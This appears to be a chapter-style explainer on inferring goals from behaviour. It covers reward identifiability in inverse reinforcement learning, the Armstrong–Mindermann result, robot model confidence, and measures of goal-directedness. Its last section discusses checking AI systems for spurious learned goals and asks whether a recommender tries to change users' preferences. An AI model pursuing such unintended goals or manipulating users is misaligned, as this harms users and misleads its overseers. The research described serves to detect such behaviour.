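Perfectly rational behaviour reveals very little about an agent's goal, because many different rewards could explain it. A reward that is the same everywhere, like Ng and Russell's zero reward, makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) add in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the agent's behaviour is also optimal under a reward that is positive for whatever the agent does in each state and zero for everything else.

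### What a softmax policy reveals

The frequencies of a softmax actor's choices also reveal how much better one action is than another. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

On the grid with β = 1, an actor going to A starts north with probability 0.440 and west with probability 0.060. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 2, which equals the difference between the Q-values of north (−4) and west (−6). An observer who assumed β = 0.5 would infer a difference of 4 from the same probabilities but, as described earlier, would still rank all policies correctly.

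Even if β is known, the policy doesn't fully determine the reward function, because the equation compares actions within one state and doesn't show how good the state itself is. If all four moves are available in each of the 49 squares, a reward function consists of 196 numbers. The four probabilities in each square must add up to 1, so the policy provides only three independent numbers per square, or 147 in total, which leaves 49 undetermined.

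One way to use this freedom is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path, the added terms cancel except for the one at the start, so the Q-value of every action in a state changes by the same amount. Suppose the woman on the street is going to her office and each step has a reward of −1. If Φ is minus her distance from the office, adding the terms changes the reward for a step east to 0 and for a step west to −2. At position 4, the Q-values change from −6 and −8 to 0 and −2, but the difference is still 2. Her behaviour is therefore the same whether she wants to reach the office with little effort or only dislikes going west.

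When outcomes depend on chance, there is a second way to change the reward without changing the softmax policy, which is to redistribute it among an action's possible outcomes while keeping its expected value the same. For example, a softmax actor treats a bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails the same as one that pays 5 either way. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these two changes are the only ones that leave the softmax policy unchanged, and that the same is true for an actor who maximises causal entropy. Neither change affects how policies rank in the environment where the observer learned the reward.

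Differences between rewards that fit the same behaviour can matter a great deal in a new environment. If someone replaces the coin with one that always lands heads, the first bet is worth 10 and the second is still worth 5. An actor who could have a sure 7 instead should take the first bet but refuse the second. Skalse and Abate show that any change in the transition probabilities, however small, allows such disagreements, and so does a change of discount factor in any task where actions have consequences. Two rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly can be the maximum distance apart in the new environment, which is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This worst case considers every conceivable reward function. An observer with a short list of possible destinations faces much less risk, because goals A and B already produce different softmax policies.

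### Watching the actor in several settings

Seeing how the actor responds to a change of setting can also help the observer. Suppose a walker comes to a fork where the left path ends in a garden and the right path in a library. With β = 1, the walker goes left 73% of the time, so going left is worth about 1 more than going right. The walker may prefer the left path itself or the garden. Then the garden and library swap places, and the walker goes left only 35% of the time, so going left is now worth about 0.6 less than going right. If the left path contributes x to the difference and the garden contributes y, then x + y = 1 before the swap and x − y = −0.6 after it, so the path contributes 0.2 and the garden 0.8.

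Cao and colleagues prove that, for actors who maximise reward plus entropy with a known β, two sufficiently different environments, or often just two different discount factors, determine the reward up to an added constant. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned "sufficiently different" into a computable test. The test arranges the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments in a matrix with two columns per state. The reward is identifiable up to the constant exactly when the matrix's rank, its number of independent columns, is one less than its total number of columns. If the states are 49 squares, the matrix has 98 columns and its rank must be 97. The difference of one corresponds to the added constant, which cannot be inferred from behaviour.

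The test is fragile when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, because tiny errors in those estimates can change the rank. Cao and colleagues add that two environments may pass the test in theory but be so similar that small errors in the estimated policy cause large errors in the inferred reward. The reward is easier to identify when it is restricted to a few known features.

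A deadline can replace the second environment. If the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows what each final position is worth, the actor's last choice depends only on immediate rewards, and the observer can infer from earlier choices how the actor values different states. On the seven-by-seven grid, this would require a deadline of only seven moves if the actor starts in the middle and may also stand still, given enough repetitions.

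Some preferences never affect behaviour. Someone may love sunny days, but she can't change the weather, so her love of sun adds the same amount to the value of every option she has. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of observed experts is enough to identify the full reward when the state includes a variable that, like the weather, changes independently of everything else. This missing information doesn't matter as long as the actor can't influence the variable. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that is not fully identified is still good enough to plan optimally in a new environment.

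### Separating goals from irrationality

These results assume that the observer knows how the actor turns rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an actor as a reward function together with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the actor's biases and mistakes. Even if the observer knows the whole policy, every possible reward function fits it, because for each reward function some planner produces that policy.

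Here are four explanations of a woman who takes the shortest way home:

| Her planner | Her reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best plan | Being at home is good |
| Chooses the worst plan | Being at home is bad |
| Follows this route whatever the reward | Nothing matters |
| Takes the step with the highest immediate reward | Each step she actually takes is good in itself |

Watching her in more places doesn't rule out the explanation in the second row, that she wants to avoid home but chooses the worst plan for doing so. If a wall blocks her way, the best plan for reaching home and the worst plan for avoiding it lead to the same detour.

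The explanations predict the same next step, but anyone who wants to help her needs to know which is right, because helping would mean driving her home under one explanation and keeping her away under another. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that if an assistant can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, it risks at least half of the largest loss that any policy could cause.

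Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Given such a program for the simplest pair that fits her behaviour, a short extra piece of code can apply the planner to the reward to produce her policy. Another short piece can turn that policy into a planner that follows it regardless of the reward, and set the reward to zero. This empty explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. The last row of the table can be almost as short for the same reason, and it takes little code to change the two signs that turn any explanation into its mirror image.

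Simplicity favours the empty explanations over the sensible one only if the sensible one is much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, arguing that it must include a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. A person's policy alone doesn't settle which of their choices are mistakes, and people's judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person over time.

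The mirror image doesn't depend on this conjecture. A simplicity prior might still favour one version, since ten extra bits of code usually make an explanation about a thousand times less probable. But which version is shorter depends on the programming language. Both versions predict every action equally well, so no observation will change the odds between them.

### Replies to the argument

Inverse planning can infer a goal from behaviour because it assumes that the actor is at least roughly rational. A softmax with positive β makes better actions more likely, so someone who keeps walking home can't be trying to avoid it. Without this assumption, Shah and colleagues' method of learning planners and rewards together failed almost completely. But the assumption also means that systematic biases lead to the wrong goal, as they did for the shopper who thought shop B was shut.

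A prior over rewards can rule out some explanations of an agent's behaviour. If the observer considers only ordinary destinations as possible goals, this excludes the possibilities that the agent values nothing and that it values each particular step it took. But if the possible goals include both reaching home and avoiding it, then to choose between them the observer still needs an assumption about how the agent plans.

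People often agree about what someone wants and where she is going wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so those who agree must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones will be enough to infer people's goals. The theorem shows that more data can't replace such assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are false or hard to find.

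Another reply is to use evidence besides behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues accept the argument, so they train on behaviour paired with known rewards. They also cite studies that estimated people's β, or their mistaken beliefs about how an environment works, from tasks with known rewards. An experimenter can set up such a task by paying people to reach a target. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to say what the reward was. If the observer asks the actor, the answer is more behaviour, and the observer has to assume that it is usually honest.

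Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more ambitious reply, which treats human biases as a good use of limited thinking time in the environments where people evolved. This would provide a prior over planners, but they expect it to be extremely difficult in practice, and it would also require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's.

### When the true goal is missing

Even with a good model of the planner, the observer can infer only goals that she considers. Suppose her list for the grid contains only A, at (2, 2), and B, at (2, −2). The table shows three paths, two of them toward goals that are not on her list. She first assumes β = 1, then assigns equal prior probability to β = 1 and β = 0, where β = 0 means the agent acts at random.

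| True goal and path | Belief in A if β = 1 | Belief in A if β may be 0 | Belief that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: north, north, east, east | 0.993 | 0.957 | 0.073 |
| (0, 3), not on the list: three moves north | 0.989 | 0.684 | 0.623 |
| (−3, 0), not on the list: three moves west | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.987 |

With β fixed at 1, the observer is almost as sure of A on the second path as on the first, although A is wrong. Letting β vary lowers her confidence, and a low β under every goal on the list is a sign that none of them explains the behaviour well.

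Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use this warning to keep a small drone away from a person on foot. They call β "model confidence", because a low value need not mean the person is irrational. She may be heading for a place that isn't in the drone's model, or stepping round a coffee spill that it hasn't detected. After each movement she makes, the drone updates its estimate of β, using only about ten possible values so that the calculation is fast enough. When the estimate falls, the drone predicts a wider range of paths and plans more cautiously. Older movements gradually count for less, so confidence can recover once she is past the spill.

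The reason for a low β hardly matters for avoiding collisions, but it matters more when a robot is learning what someone wants. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a person pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things she might care about doesn't include height above the table. If it has to explain the push using that list, it will change its behaviour in a way she never asked for. The robot therefore estimates her objective and β together, so that it can detect when no objective on the list explains the push. An earlier version of the method, in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), made the robot learn less from pushes that its list explained badly, which reduced unintended learning in a user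 study.

The robot can't infer from a low β what is missing, or whether anything is. The person may have pushed clumsily, or she may have a bias that a softmax leaves out. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite error is also possible, since an objective on the list may fit a push fairly well by accident, and the robot then mistakes a missing objective for slight noise. Such accidents are more common with a longer list, and the robot then needs many varied corrections to rule out every wrong explanation. On the grid, for example, an actor heading for (3, 3) can pass through A on a shortest path, and the observer will have no reason to doubt A until the actor walks past it.

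### Is there a goal at all?

It may be that no goal explains the behaviour because the system has none. Under Dennett's intentional stance, we describe a system by its goals when this helps us predict what it will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares that description with a mechanical one. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are short.

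Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if it responds directly to its inputs and an agent if it pursues a goal. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / (P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device))

Each likelihood is an average over many possible agents or devices. In the test, a triangle moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes one of the best steps toward it, but makes a random mistake with some fixed probability. This fixed error rate replaces the softmax, so serious mistakes are as likely as minor ones. A device's next move depends on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it.

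| Path of the triangle | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | above 0.99 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | above 0.99 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | above 0.99 |
| Round in circles | below 0.01 |
| Along the walls | below 0.01 |
| At random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The path with a change of direction counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals. With a fixed goal, the path is better explained as a device's behaviour. The triangle that follows walls might also count as an agent if "avoid walls" were a possible goal. The formula therefore can't show that a system has no goal at all, only that its behaviour is better explained as a device's than by the goals on the list.

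The low probability for random movement is also misleading. Both explanations fit that path slightly worse than a model in which all four moves are equally likely at every step, so the comparison only shows which of two poor explanations fits better. Orseau and colleagues chose the paths to illustrate typical cases, and they leave open how well the results match people's judgments.

### Measuring goal-directedness

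MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses the maximum causal entropy policy π_β for the proposed goal. For an actor who chooses among n actions each time,

MEG = max over β of the expected value of Σ [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)], summed over the actor's decisions

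In one example, a mouse stands between two places, and cheese is equally likely to be in either. The mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the best-fitting β is log 2, or about 0.69, and the softmax policy with that β also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability this policy assigns to the mouse's choice is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

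Because β is fitted, the score doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities. If the cheese is worth twice as much, the best β is half as large. An actor scores 0 for any goal it can't influence. But because β may be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MEG measures how strongly behaviour depends on the cheese, so it doesn't distinguish wanting the cheese from avoiding it unless the user makes the score negative when the actor does worse than chance.

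When the goal is unknown, the user lists the things the actor might care about, and a program searches for the reward based on them that gives the highest score. The choice of list can determine the result. If the list includes the actor's own actions, every actor that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because a reward for doing exactly that predicts its behaviour perfectly. The last explanation in the table about the woman walking home uses this kind of reward.

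MEG also compares a goal only with chance, not with a mechanical description. A thermostat can therefore get the maximum score for keeping a room at the right temperature, although Orseau and colleagues regard thermostats as a borderline case.

### Inferring the goals of AI systems

The designers of an AI system may know which reward it was built to maximise, so they can check an inferred goal against it, which isn't possible with a person. MacDermott and colleagues ran this kind of check in a small gridworld, where an agent has to reach a corner while wind pushes it toward a cliff. As they replaced more of the agent's best actions with random ones, its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) fell toward 0, both for the true reward and for the best reward that a neural network could find.

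In the other test, the task was made easier by enlarging the goal from one square to a region, and the optimal policy was computed each time. MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies do well on an easy task and success is therefore weaker evidence of a goal. MEG for the best reward the network could find stayed high, because that reward was narrower than the true one. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, so it behaved like an agent that wanted only those squares. Its behaviour was good evidence that it had a goal, but was misleading about which goal it had.

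Intermediate steps create a similar ambiguity. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an actor can influence an outcome only through some intermediate state, its behaviour is at least as goal-directed toward that state as toward the outcome. A mouse that can get the cheese only by reaching a certain square looks at least as interested in the square as in the cheese. This helps an observer who wants early evidence of a long-term aim, because a system pursuing that aim must also appear to pursue the nearer states it depends on. But the observer can't tell from this behaviour whether the system values those states for themselves or only as a means to the outcome.

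Knowing the training reward doesn't always reveal the goal either, because a system may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward. If the cheese always lay under a lamp during training, a mouse that wants cheese and one that wants light behave alike. Moving the lamp away from the cheese distinguishes the two goals, just as swapping the garden and the library did. MEG measures behaviour only in the situations the system meets, so it gives both mice the same score until someone makes such a change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest such interventions to tell true goals from spurious ones.

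With language models, it is unclear what to count as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very insightful, since a reward for writing exactly that text could explain everything. It is more useful to test for goals outside the output, such as whether a program that recommends articles is trying to change its users' preferences. But MEG requires running other policies in the same environment to see what they would achieve, which is easy in a gridworld and much harder when the environment includes people. The calculation may also become intractable for large systems. MacDermott and colleagues propose looking inside the system as well, by searching for rewards that depend on a neural network's internal states.
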